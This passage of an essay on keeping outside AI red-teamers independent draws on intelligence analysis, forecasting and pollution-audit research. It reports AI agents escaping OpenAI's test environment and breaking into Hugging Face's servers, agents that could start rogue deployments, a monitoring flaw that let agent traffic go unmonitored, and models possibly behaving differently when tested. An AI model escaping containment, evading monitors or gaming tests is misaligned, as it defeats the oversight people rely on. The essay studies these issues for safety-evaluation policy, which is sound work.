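The direct route matters because it prevents a middle manager from quietly burying the criticism. But the unit already existed when Hamas surprised Israel on 7 October 2023, so having an official critic evidently does not ensure that anyone will see a danger or act on it.

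After the inquiry into September 11, the U.S. Congress made red-teaming a legal duty in the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*. The Act created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee the intelligence agencies, and required the director to make someone responsible for ensuring that they carry out "alternative analysis", which the Act equates with red-team analysis. The agencies have to do this only "as appropriate", which left them a good deal of discretion.

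Other parts of the law deal with independence. The person who checks the quality of finished reports may not help write them. Analysts in the director's office can take complaints about bias or political pressure to a designated official, and, as the law now stands, staff across the agencies take part in a yearly survey on objectivity. Congress also tried to change who was in the vetted pool by telling the CIA to emphasise hiring people of diverse backgrounds to improve its capabilities.

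In Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) requires analysts to consider contrary information and assess plausible alternatives to their main conclusion, especially when the uncertainty is great or an unlikely event would do great harm. For each alternative, they should name developments that would make it more or less likely. They must also point out significant disagreements between agencies.

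Directive 203 gives fixed meanings to words about probability, such as 55 to 80% for "likely" and 20 to 45% for "unlikely". An analyst who meant 30% could no longer write "fair chance" and leave a president to guess the number. Rules like this are easy to follow, but they cannot make a group come up with an explanation that none of its members has thought of. A team can also list alternatives without taking them seriously. ODNI reports the results of its reviews to Congress and the agencies, so the public has little evidence of how well the standards work.

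In Directive 205, *Analytic Outreach* (2013), ODNI calls contact with people outside the vetted pool essential and lets agencies consult and pay both Americans and foreigners. Analysts must weigh the security risks against the expected benefits and coordinate work overseas or with foreigners in advance. Only people with a suitable clearance may see classified or sensitive information. A foreign historian can therefore explain how a religious movement recruits followers without learning which of its leaders the agency is eavesdropping on.

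An earlier version of the directive warned that needless restrictions on contact could leave "debatable judgments" unchallenged. The Federation of American Scientists, a group that campaigns against excessive secrecy, quoted this warning in *DNI Tells Analysts to Establish Broader Outside Ties* and complained that agencies offered outsiders little in return. For instance, the CIA would not release even unclassified publications from its Open Source Center to the public. Experts who receive nothing useful may stop helping, and those who continue may be the ones who want a closer relationship with the agency.

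### Assigned critics and real dissenters

Using a devil's advocate appeals to secretive organisations because they can assign the role to someone they have already vetted. Psychologists have tested whether an assigned devil's advocate works as well as a real dissenter.

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes two of these experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, four people separated by partitions discussed by computer how much money an injured person should receive. They could choose among eight ranges, from $1–$75,000 to over $525,000. Every participant privately favoured less than $150,000.

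The messages participants saw were actually prewritten. In some groups, everyone appeared to agree. In others, one person argued for a much larger sum, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical either way. Afterwards, the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case.

People who faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides and produced more ideas of their own, while those who faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts in favour of their original position. Facing the devil's advocate seems to have helped them convince themselves they were right.

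The second experiment appeared in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, by Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001). Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then suggested as many solutions as they could. An accomplice of the researchers typed the same dissenting comments each time, in one of four roles:

- a sincere dissenter
- a devil's advocate whose real opinion the group did not know
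- a devil's advocate who was known to disagree with the assigned position
- a devil's advocate who was known to believe it

Only the sincere dissenter led people to suggest more solutions and more creative ones. The three kinds of devil's advocate had similar effects. Even a person who believed the argument lost the advantage once the group knew the experimenter had assigned the role. Nemeth's explanation is that an assigned critic shows no courage, and that there is little point in trying to persuade someone who is playing a part.

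Charles Schwenk's *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990), a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, is more encouraging. Schwenk found that people generally made better decisions after a devil's advocate had criticised a plan than after hearing only an expert's advice. The results were less consistent for dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also proposes a rival plan. In a later paper, Valacich and Schwenk summarised past research as showing that both techniques lead to better decisions than expert advice that nobody challenges.

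The two sets of results mostly concern different questions. Schwenk compared having a devil's advocate with having no critic, while Nemeth and colleagues mainly asked whether an assigned critic could replace a real one. An organisation might therefore benefit from appointing a devil's advocate if it would otherwise have no critic, and benefit more from finding someone who actually disagrees. Another experiment suggests that a devil's advocate and real disagreement can work together. Three-person groups made repeated decisions about money, and a devil's advocate made them less likely to persist with a failing choice when the members had begun with different preferences.

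All these studies were short exercises, and Nemeth and colleagues measured people's thoughts and suggestions, not whether a real decision turned out well. Unlike a scripted dissenter, a sincere one may face dislike or exclusion by colleagues and may persist after the evidence contradicts their view, much as Team B did.

### Uncleared forecasters and the classified market

Forecasting tests more directly what vetted experts with secret information can do. In 2010 the US intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network. In a prediction market, people trade contracts on future events. When a contract that pays $1 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon costs $0.60, the traders put the chance of a test at about 60%. The classified market used points instead of money. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz,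 2022) reports that the market received about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people.

The research agency behind the market, IARPA, also funded a contest among university teams whose forecasters did not need clearances. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It trained thousands of volunteers to avoid common errors, put some of them in teams and gave more weight to the forecasts of the most accurate, whom it called superforecasters.

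In November 2013 the columnist David Ignatius reported that the project's top forecasters did about 30% better than analysts who could read intercepted messages. Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, and colleagues later compared results on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. They used the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so a lower score is better. The project's best method scored about 0.15, roughly 35% lower than the classified market's score of about 0.23.

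This does not mean that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by a third, though many people took it that way. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) explains that the best method was a formula that combined forecasts from many ordinary volunteers and some superforecasters. It weighted people partly by their past accuracy, then pushed the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%. The classified market had no such formula.

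Goldstein and colleagues found that the classified market and the Good Judgment Project's own market did about equally well. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the classified market. Much of the gap may therefore have come from how the project combined opinions, not from who held them. Consistent with this, AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that superforecasters beat the project's own market by about as much as the project beat the classified one.

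Goldstein and colleagues also chose the formula after seeing the results, which can exaggerate its advantage, though several other formulas came within 2% of it. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, accept that the study did not compare superforecasters alone with analysts. But they say a superforecaster market that began a year later did about as well as the winning formula, and they see this as indirect evidence that superforecasters would have beaten the classified market. The two groups never competed on the same questions in the same kind of market.

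The classified traders' level of expertise is also unclear. Christian Ruhl, commenting on the consultancy's review, notes that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. Traders may also have treated the market as a game or a break from work. Ruhl adds that a "secrecy heuristic", the tendency to trust information more because it is secret, could have misled people with access to classified reports.

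The surviving result, more modest but still surprising, is that volunteers without clearances did about as well on these questions in a market as people with access to secrets. This doesn't show that secrets are useless, since many of the 139 events may have depended mainly on public information.

In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared the classified market with the agencies' ordinary reports. They asked five analysts to read reports and estimate the probabilities that the reports implied. The market's probabilities were closer to the truth by 0.114 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

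Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, found that this method was flawed because the five readers gave their own forecasts just before interpreting each report, and their interpretations leaned towards their own opinions. The more accurate a reader's own forecasts were, the more accurate the reports seemed. Working alone, the readers had an average Brier score of 0.194, close to the market's 0.188. Mandel concludes that the study can't show whether the market was more accurate than the reports, or whether any advantage came from using a crowd.

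The agencies made little use of the market in any case. One person told Samotin and colleagues that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited it. Its funding ended in 2020 after no agency agreed to take permanent responsibility for it. In 25 interviews with officials who knew about the forecasting programmes, 60% mentioned bureaucratic politics as an obstacle, 56% a lack of interest in numerical probabilities and 48% doubts or ignorance about accuracy. Only 8% mentioned difficulty of use or a lack of transparency. The researchers found the officials mostly through existing contacts, so the percentages may not represent the agencies as a whole.

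### What applies to testing AI models

Strong opinions are less of a problem in a red-teamer whose findings others can reproduce than in an intelligence analyst. Nobody in 1976 could prove what Soviet leaders intended, so Team B's prior beliefs strongly influenced its conclusions. A red-teamer who says a model will write attack code can supply the prompt, and the lab can run it again. Someone who thinks AI is about to cause a catastrophe and someone who thinks the danger is hype may both be worth inviting, because each will try things the other would not.

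This also makes devil's advocates more useful than Nemeth's experiments suggest, because a working jailbreak is just as convincing when a manager assigned someone to look for it. But assigned testers are limited by what they can imagine. A vetted engineer told to think like a Brazilian nurse may write fluent prompts about overdoses without knowing what callers to a crisis line ask.

An unusual person can contribute more to a red team than to a group of forecasters whose predictions are averaged. One forecaster in ten who foresees a coup will hardly change the average, but a lab learns that its model gives dangerous advice in Portuguese even if only one tester in ten finds the flaw. This holds only if the lab doesn't discard findings that just one person reports.

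The difference is smaller when testers find nothing, because the lab then has to interpret incomplete evidence, as an intelligence analyst does. The model may be safe, the testers may have lacked skill or time, or the model may have behaved differently because it detected a test. A rule like the one in Directive 203 would help by requiring testers to list these explanations and state what evidence would favour each.

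Tests for scheming are especially likely to repeat Team B's mistake about submarines. A tester who is sure that a model is hiding its intentions could treat a lack of evidence as proof of concealment, while one who is sure that models have no intentions could explain away real warning signs. Both should say before the test which results would change their minds. A lab that wants a balanced judgement should also include testers who expect different answers.

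The forecasting results are a weaker guide to who needs access, because the volunteers could answer most questions from public sources, while a red-teamer has to use the model. But outsiders without access can suggest which harms to look for, as foreign experts can for analysts under Directive 205. Labs could also follow the simplest lesson of the Bay of Pigs and ask for criticism from people who have already passed their checks but don't work on the project. This would add few new people who could leak.

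Labs can also plant known flaws in a model to check whether red-teamers share blind spots. Intelligence agencies mostly can't run this kind of test, because they can't create events such as revolutions to see whether their analysts would predict them.

Finding a flaw is useful only if someone has to deal with it. The Department of Energy's specialists were right about the tubes, but their view did not prevail, and the classified market produced forecasts for a decade that hardly anyone cited. A nurse's report of bad advice about overdoses could easily have as little effect if no team at the lab is responsible for medical answers in Portuguese.

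## How dependence on the lab affects a trusted tester

A tester who finds a flaw must decide how strongly to describe it and how hard to press the lab about it. The lab may control the tester's next contract, a possible job or permission to publish, and any of these could lead the tester to write a milder report. Testers whom a lab has chosen and repeatedly trusted may also share its assumptions or soften their findings, a tendency called trusted-insider bias. Security vetting does little to prevent this bias, because a biased tester may keep every secret and obey every rule.

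Researchers can't detect the bias from a single report, since a softened report on a flawed model may look just like an honest report on a safe one. They need a comparison, such as a second measurement of the same thing or a change in who pays. The strongest experiment of this kind concerns factory pollution in India.

### Payment

If payment biases inspectors, those paid by the company they inspect should report better results than a neutral party would, and the gap should shrink when someone else pays them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested both predictions in the state of Gujarat.

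Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, samples the air and waste water, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution board. An audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the usual fee was well below the cost of doing the work properly. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

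The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. The researchers randomly assigned about half to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 240 | 233 |
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Average fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees (about $900) |
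| Repeat measurements | None that auditors knew of | A random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay in the second year |
| Audits that falsely showed compliance | 29% | About 6% |

Staff from engineering colleges made the repeat measurements without warning, typically within two weeks of the auditor's visit. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. Late that year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' figures with a neutral reading in both groups.

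Under the old system, many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, where they would attract little attention. Auditors' figures were on average 0.30 standard deviations lower than the colleges'. The new system closed 50% to 70% of that gap. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, mainly because the dirtiest of them had cut their emissions.

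Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The improvement remained when the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems, so the new system had not simply attracted more honest auditors. A lab that relies on choosing people of good character should take this result seriously.

The experiment can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because every plant in the treatment group received all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support one another. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring an auditor work, even if some measurements were repeated. They also found weaker, non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped. About three in ten plants submitted no audit in a given year, with no significant difference between the two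 groups.

Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

### Bias without dishonesty

Most AI evaluators would never knowingly report a false result, as auditors in Gujarat did with pollution readings, but dependence on a lab could still bias their judgement. Don Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman explain how this could happen to financial auditors in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006). Under their theory of "moral seduction", honest professionals drift towards a client's view through a series of small judgements, each of which seems reasonable at the time. They may never notice the influence, so penalties for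 deliberate fraud do little to stop it.

The 2006 article proposes a theory based on earlier research and reports no new experiment. Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Moore had described some of that research in 2002. In one experiment, students read identical information about a fictional company for sale, some playing the seller's auditor and others the buyer's. The researchers then offered them a reward for estimating the value impartial experts would give. The seller's auditors still gave estimates about 30% higher on average than the buyer's auditors, although exaggerating could only cost them money. They had apparently come to believe the figure that suited their client.

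In another experiment, 139 experienced auditors judged five sets of ambiguous accounts. They were more likely to approve the accounts if the researchers had asked them to imagine that the company had hired them. Both experiments used imaginary clients. A real relationship lasting years could have a stronger effect, but auditors with real clients also have a reputation to protect, which might weaken the effect.

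The theory applies well to the parts of AI testing that depend on judgement, such as deciding whether an answer about pathogens would help a beginner, or whether a model that disabled a monitor was scheming or confused. The theory applies less to a jailbreak that anyone can reproduce, though a tester who likes the lab may be quicker to stop looking for one after an afternoon without results.

### How far the Gujarat result applies to AI

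As with the Gujarat auditors, the company being examined usually chooses the AI evaluators and often pays them. But the size of the effect may be very different, because many evaluators work for non-profits that exist to warn the public about AI, and a few decline the labs' money. Evaluators also have no obvious reason to skip the tests, since testing is the interesting part of the job.

Repeat measurements would be harder to interpret in AI. Two competent people who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but two competent red teams may find different flaws because they think differently. If a second team finds more flaws, that doesn't prove the first was lenient. A fairer check would be to give the answers the first team recorded to graders who don't know which lab made the model or who paid for the test, and see whether they rate the danger higher than the first team did.

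Random assignment also needs enough qualified people. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, but only a few organisations can test a model for scheming. A lottery among all evaluators would give some of that work to people who can't do it.

OpenAI said in 2025 that it offers all its outside assessors compensation, in money, free use of its models or both, and that some decline. It promises that no payment depends on the result, but a tester may still hope for another contract. Researchers could look for bias by comparing the findings of paid and unpaid evaluators of the same model, but the comparison would currently be hard to interpret because each evaluator tends to study a different risk.

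An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund for assessments, initially through the Frontier Model Forum. This resembles Gujarat's central pool. But the Forum is the companies' own association, and if each lab still picked its testers, the fund would change only who pays them. The Gujarat auditors also knew that the plant could not replace them and that someone might check their figures.

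### The wish to be invited back

A tester who wants to be invited back has a reason to be agreeable, even without pay. If this incentive matters, we would expect labs to drop critical testers more often than others, and testers to become more candid once they no longer hope for another invitation. The experience of Nathan Labenz, an early tester of GPT-4, is relevant to both predictions.

Nathan Labenz's company, Waymark, was a small OpenAI customer and received early access to the model in August 2022. Its abilities impressed him so much that he asked to join the safety review. He recalls in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that he worked on the review for two months, 80 hours a week, without pay. The first version of the model was helpful-only. OpenAI expected a later "safety" version to refuse harmful requests, but simple tricks could get it to comply.

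Labenz asked whether the company had set conditions for releasing the model and how it would control stronger ones. Staff replied that they had a plan but could not discuss it. According to his interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he told them he might have to take his concerns to someone else, and they neither encouraged nor forbade him. He then described the model's abilities to a few people in AI safety, who advised him to approach OpenAI's board. The board member he spoke to had seen a demonstration but had never used the model.

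Another red-teamer told OpenAI about these conversations. The company removed Labenz from the programme, saying he had been talking to people outside it. The board member then wrote to him that she had heard he was "guilty of indiscretions" and would look into the matter internally.

Labenz is the source for both sides of this story. By his account, OpenAI had a real complaint, because he had discussed a secret model with outsiders before he reached the board. He also had a real safety concern, and the people he reported to would not tell him whether anyone was dealing with it. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have removed a tester who had praised the model to the same outsiders, so we can't tell from this case whether it was punishing criticism or simply enforcing a confidentiality rule.

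Labenz's later silence is clearer evidence of dependence. He had found a prompt that made GPT-4 write targeted phishing messages, and by his account it worked on every version until GPT-4 Turbo, about a year later. He kept quiet about it, partly to avoid helping criminals and partly because he worried about damaging his relationship with OpenAI. He told the story in November 2023, after the board's brief dismissal of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made him think that speaking openly would do no harm. He was not hostile to the company, since he had supported GPT-4's release and praised much of its later work. If an unpaid volunteer whom the lab had already removed felt this pressure, a group that depends on regular access may well feel it too.

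### Jobs on both sides

Testers may also hope to work for the lab one day. If that hope softens their reports, testers who later joined the lab should have written milder reports about it than colleagues who did not, especially in their last months as evaluators. The existing evidence shows only that some testers go on to work for labs, but a researcher could check for this effect by asking readers to grade how critical old reports are without knowing who wrote them.

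Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research before joining OpenAI. Jasmine Wang led a team at UK AISI between two periods at OpenAI, and Tomek Korbak came to OpenAI from Anthropic. The prospect of such a move could make evaluators more sympathetic to a future employer. These moves can also bring people into a lab who are used to questioning it.

The same incentive can affect a whole organisation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, which studies the internals of models, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire declined and is now one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. Its refusal suggests that it was not seeking a sale, but owners who did want to sell would have a strong reason to avoid offending the buyer. OpenAI's rules for the embedded pilot provide for disclosing conflicts of interest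 and cooling-off periods.

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni around the beginning of October 2026. They were employees rather than outside testers, but Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during an investigation that embarrassed the company. In July, OpenAI had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

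Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department had not. Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

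OpenAI disputes this. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), the company also described a pattern of misconduct. It did not give details or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

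In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they acted within the rules and norms of the time. They say OpenAI was working out its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, and they deny leaking a story about the design of the company's Astra model.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could make outside testing harder, because employees who are unsure which conversations the company allows will probably tell testers less. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. Clear rules would help whether or not the researchers had broken the old ones.

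They also feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. It did not. In November, OpenAI named METR one of its embedded assessors, though critics thought the access was too narrow.

### Shared assumptions

Testers with no financial tie to a lab may still think like its staff. If they share the staff's assumptions, they will investigate the dangers the lab already worries about, and newcomers will find problems that both groups missed. Team B had a shared blind spot of this kind despite its independence from the CIA.

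In AI safety, the people who build models and the people who test them often know one another and work on the same problems. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak, Wang and Balesni started a cross-industry paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought. Such agreement may mean that the experts are right about an important risk, but it also means that a lab can hire from three different evaluators and still get much the same list of things to test.

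Labenz's account gives a small example of a blind spot shared by testers and the lab. He says that only about half of GPT-4's roughly 30 red-teamers were active, and that few knew how to get good results from a language model. One reported that GPT-4 was no better than GPT-3. OpenAI's staff also seemed unsure what they had built. They asked him whether it might be useful in office work, when he already preferred it to seeing a doctor. When he reported the tricks that defeated the safety version, an employee at first couldn't reproduce them. Labenz had learned to write prompts while building a product, and that seems to have helped him more than a degree in a risk area helped the others. However, he is describing his own success, and the model's later reputation may have affected his memory.

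Testers can also pick up a lab's assumptions from its instructions. In September 2026 OpenAI published priorities and principles for its outside assessors, including four areas it wants them to examine. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the first as the company's safety cases, structured arguments that it is managing an activity's risks adequately. OpenAI wants assessors to ask whether the evidence supports each argument and whether staff followed its conditions. It also wants them to ask whether training rewards deception. Another area is whether safeguards hold up against jailbreaks and stop models from helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

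Under these principles, a safety claim should state its assumptions and limits, which gives an assessor something definite to challenge. OpenAI also says it wants assessors to identify risks it may have missed. But OpenAI chose the areas, and they mostly reflect dangers its staff already work on.

### Control over publication

A lab that can edit or block a report can make the public account misleading even if the tester is unbiased. Evidence of this would be a public report milder than the private one, with cuts that removed embarrassing facts more often than dangerous or secret ones. Checking would require comparing both versions, which confidentiality agreements usually prevent.

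OpenAI's 2025 sample contract requires testers to get the company's approval before publishing. It also makes its own terms confidential, so a tester who thinks they are unfair may not be free to disclose them. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing part of the terms itself. In one published excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years for everything except trade secrets.

OpenAI has less control over what evaluators publish after it releases a model. It said in a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey that evaluators may publish without approval if they run their tests on the released model. They still need permission to publish findings from before its release. OpenAI has the final say over what appears in its system cards, though it shows evaluators any summary of their work before publishing it.

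A tester can repeat an ordinary jailbreak after launch and publish the result freely. This protection is useful, but it comes too late to inform the release decision, where the finding would have mattered most. It also doesn't cover findings that depended on special access. If a tester learned something from a version without safeguards, they may not be able to reproduce it on the public model.

The Chinese company Zhipu AI gave a more permissive answer in the same survey, saying that its evaluators could publish without approval in some cases. It preferred not to name the evaluators, so outsiders can't ask them whether they felt free to publish. Elon Musk's company xAI said that it had commissioned no outside testing of its model before release.

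OpenAI's principles of September 2026 give a lab time to fix problems before assessors publish, and let it request redactions. Such a delay is normal in software security, where early publication can help attackers. A right to request redactions is weaker than a right of approval, as long as the assessor can refuse. Under Apollo's terms for the embedded pilot, OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

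In late 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition whose members include METR and Transluce, released AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for access, transparency and independence in outside evaluations. A common minimum helps because an evaluator who demands the right to publish may otherwise lose the work to one who doesn't. But the standard is voluntary, and a lab that dislikes the conditions can hire someone outside the coalition.

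Even full freedom to publish is of limited use if the lab decides what the tester sees. In a September 2026 letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI why it had given METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, data from only a limited period when they investigated a rogue operation by OpenAI's agents, and whether it had refused any of their requests. These were a critic's questions rather than findings, and there may have been good reasons for the limit. But even an honest report can miss problems that occurred outside the period the tester was allowed to examine.

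### What a long relationship makes possible

Evaluators who work with the same labs for years can reasonably reply that a stranger may be more independent but wouldn't know which logs to request or whom to ask about them, and that a lab would be unlikely to hand them over anyway. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered four weeks in February and March 2026, is the best example of what evaluators can achieve when they and the labs know each other well.

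Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. They gave METR access to internal models and a wide range of unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI agents. METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It considered whether the agents could do harm, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

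METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected this to change within months. The finding was unwelcome to four companies that were selling similar agents to the public. METR could hardly have reached it with only chat access to the agents, and one company's records would not have supported a judgement about the industry.

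The relationship also improved METR's terms. Earlier agreements required it to submit some reports for approval. This time the companies could decide which of their own secrets METR disclosed but had no right to approve the report as a whole. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor changes in response.

A footnote describes what METR gave up in return. Any company could leave the project without public notice until it had approved the use of its information, so a company that disliked the early results could have been left out of the report. Companies could also remove or anonymise unpublished details about themselves. METR mentioned such cuts only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details went unreported.

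METR says that it depends on good working relationships with companies and that this affected its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. An evaluator with no ties might have left out the same claims because they were hard to defend, but METR doesn't say that it applied the same test to flattering claims.

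This is the most direct evidence of trusted-insider bias in AI testing, and it comes from the evaluator itself. It suggests that the relationship influenced emphasis and detail more than the main conclusion, which METR says it stands by. Readers have to take some of this on trust because they can't see what METR left out. But METR has continued to publish uncomfortable findings. In November 2026, its report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models led to calls for regulation, according to NPR.

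METR tentatively planned to repeat the four-company exercise in late 2026. In the first round, a company could have withdrawn without readers knowing it had taken part. If one of the four is missing from the next report, readers will notice, even if METR can't tell them why.

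## Arrangements that combine secure access with independent testers

A lab can limit what testers can access and take with them, so that protecting an unreleased model depends less on trusting them. To protect the testers' independence, it can also give up some control over who they are and what they publish. So far, labs have done more to limit access than to give up this control.

### Matching access to risk

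In a January 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside testers. Each level combines access to the model with information about it and time to use both.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the lab | Time | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box, including versions without safeguards | Mostly minimal, such as topics left out of the training data | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
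| 2 | Adds grey-box tools, such as next-word probabilities | Substantial, such as how the lab ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | Large gains in ability |
| 3 | Adds white-box tools, such as activations and gradients | Comprehensive, such as full internal reports | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or release decisions that depend on the result |

This lowers the risk of theft because most tests don't involve the model's internals. The paper argues that existing safeguards already make level 2 practical. When the paper was published, outside evaluators had apparently never tried white-box methods on a closed model.

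Deeper access can partly make up for a short test, since seeing next-word probabilities gives testers a steadier estimate from fewer attempts. But extra documents help little if testers have no time to read them, and they are a poor substitute for white-box access when testers are looking for backdoors.

The scheme is somewhat circular, because the lab has to judge how risky a model is before the test meant to measure that risk. If staff mistake a large change for a minor update, testers get level 1 and are less likely to correct the mistake. A lab could reduce this problem by letting an outsider set the level. Level 1 also includes versions without safeguards, so even testers at that level need more than light vetting.

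### Secure rooms and lab-owned computers

Charnock also led a later paper, with Williams and colleagues, for GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that deep access is safer in the lab's offices than over the internet, where a thief could steal a tester's login.

Other industries already give outsiders controlled access to confidential material. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank provides a lockable room and read-only access to its systems. In some American patent cases, reviewers read a company's source code on secured computers and take no copies away. An AI lab can issue testers its own laptops, limit each account to the agreed task, log what testers do and check their notes before they leave.

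These measures guard against stolen logins, copied files and honest mistakes. They offer less protection against testers sharing what they remember, since people who work in a lab's office overhear conversations and learn how its engineers solve problems. One remedy is a cooling-off period before a tester may join a rival. The GovAI paper suggests that, with strict enough rules, an embedded assessor could in some respects be less likely to carry secrets to a competitor than the lab's own employees, who may be free to move there directly.

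Testers who work inside a lab can also find flaws that remote testers would probably miss. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor its internal AI agents. The employee found that changing one setting mislabelled an agent's traffic, so the monitor ignored that traffic. METR thought this flaw would be very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. METR also found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours.

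The same controls also reduce testers' independence. A lab that owns the laptop can see which files a tester opens and may guess what the tester suspects. If it also holds the notes, it may learn of a finding before the tester has decided how to present it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues accept that too much control over access and notes would damage an assessment's credibility.

Secure rooms also narrow the pool of testers. The Brazilian nurse could test a chatbot from home after work, but few employers would give her several months off to work in San Francisco, and she would need a visa.

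Testing a model in a lab's own building does not guarantee that it stays contained either. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from OpenAI's own test environment, so the incidents at two outside testers that OpenAI reported in August 2026 are a weaker reason to bring testing in-house than they might seem.

### Hiding the model from the tester and the test from the lab

The lab wants to protect its model's weights, and the tester may want to hide its questions so that the lab can't train the model to pass. Some questions are also classified, like those the US National Nuclear Security Administration used to test Claude.

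A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor whose memory even the machine's owner should be unable to read. The lab and the tester first agree on a program that will ask the model the tester's questions and release only the total score. The chip loads the program and signs a digital fingerprint of it, using a key the manufacturer built in, so both sides can check that nothing else is running. The lab then sends in the model's weights and the tester sends in the questions, both encrypted. Each side learns the score without seeing what the other sent.

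A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a sealed chip. The lab first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint of the weights that doesn't reveal them and that the lab can't later change. It then runs the model and produces a proof that the committed weights gave a particular answer. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. The same method could help show that the released model is the one outsiders tested, though the proof would also have to cover the safeguards. In its simplest form, the method keeps the weights secret but lets the lab see the testers' questions, because the lab runs the model.

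Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before labs can rely on them at scale. Enclaves also require all parties to be online at once, and users have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have extracted secrets from several enclaves by measuring side effects such as timing.

More fundamentally, red-teamers usually need to read one answer before choosing the next question. A program that releases only a score therefore suits a fixed exam better than red-teaming, but releasing every answer reveals much more about the model.

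In principle, though, an enclave would let a lab accept questions from people it would never allow into the building. The fraud investigator from Lagos could submit 200 requests for scam messages in Nigerian Pidgin without being able to steal anything. Someone would still have to mark the answers, and a program that did this inside the enclave would have to understand Pidgin. Otherwise, the lab could easily miss the same problems it usually misses.

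### Separate panels for dangerous and ordinary risks

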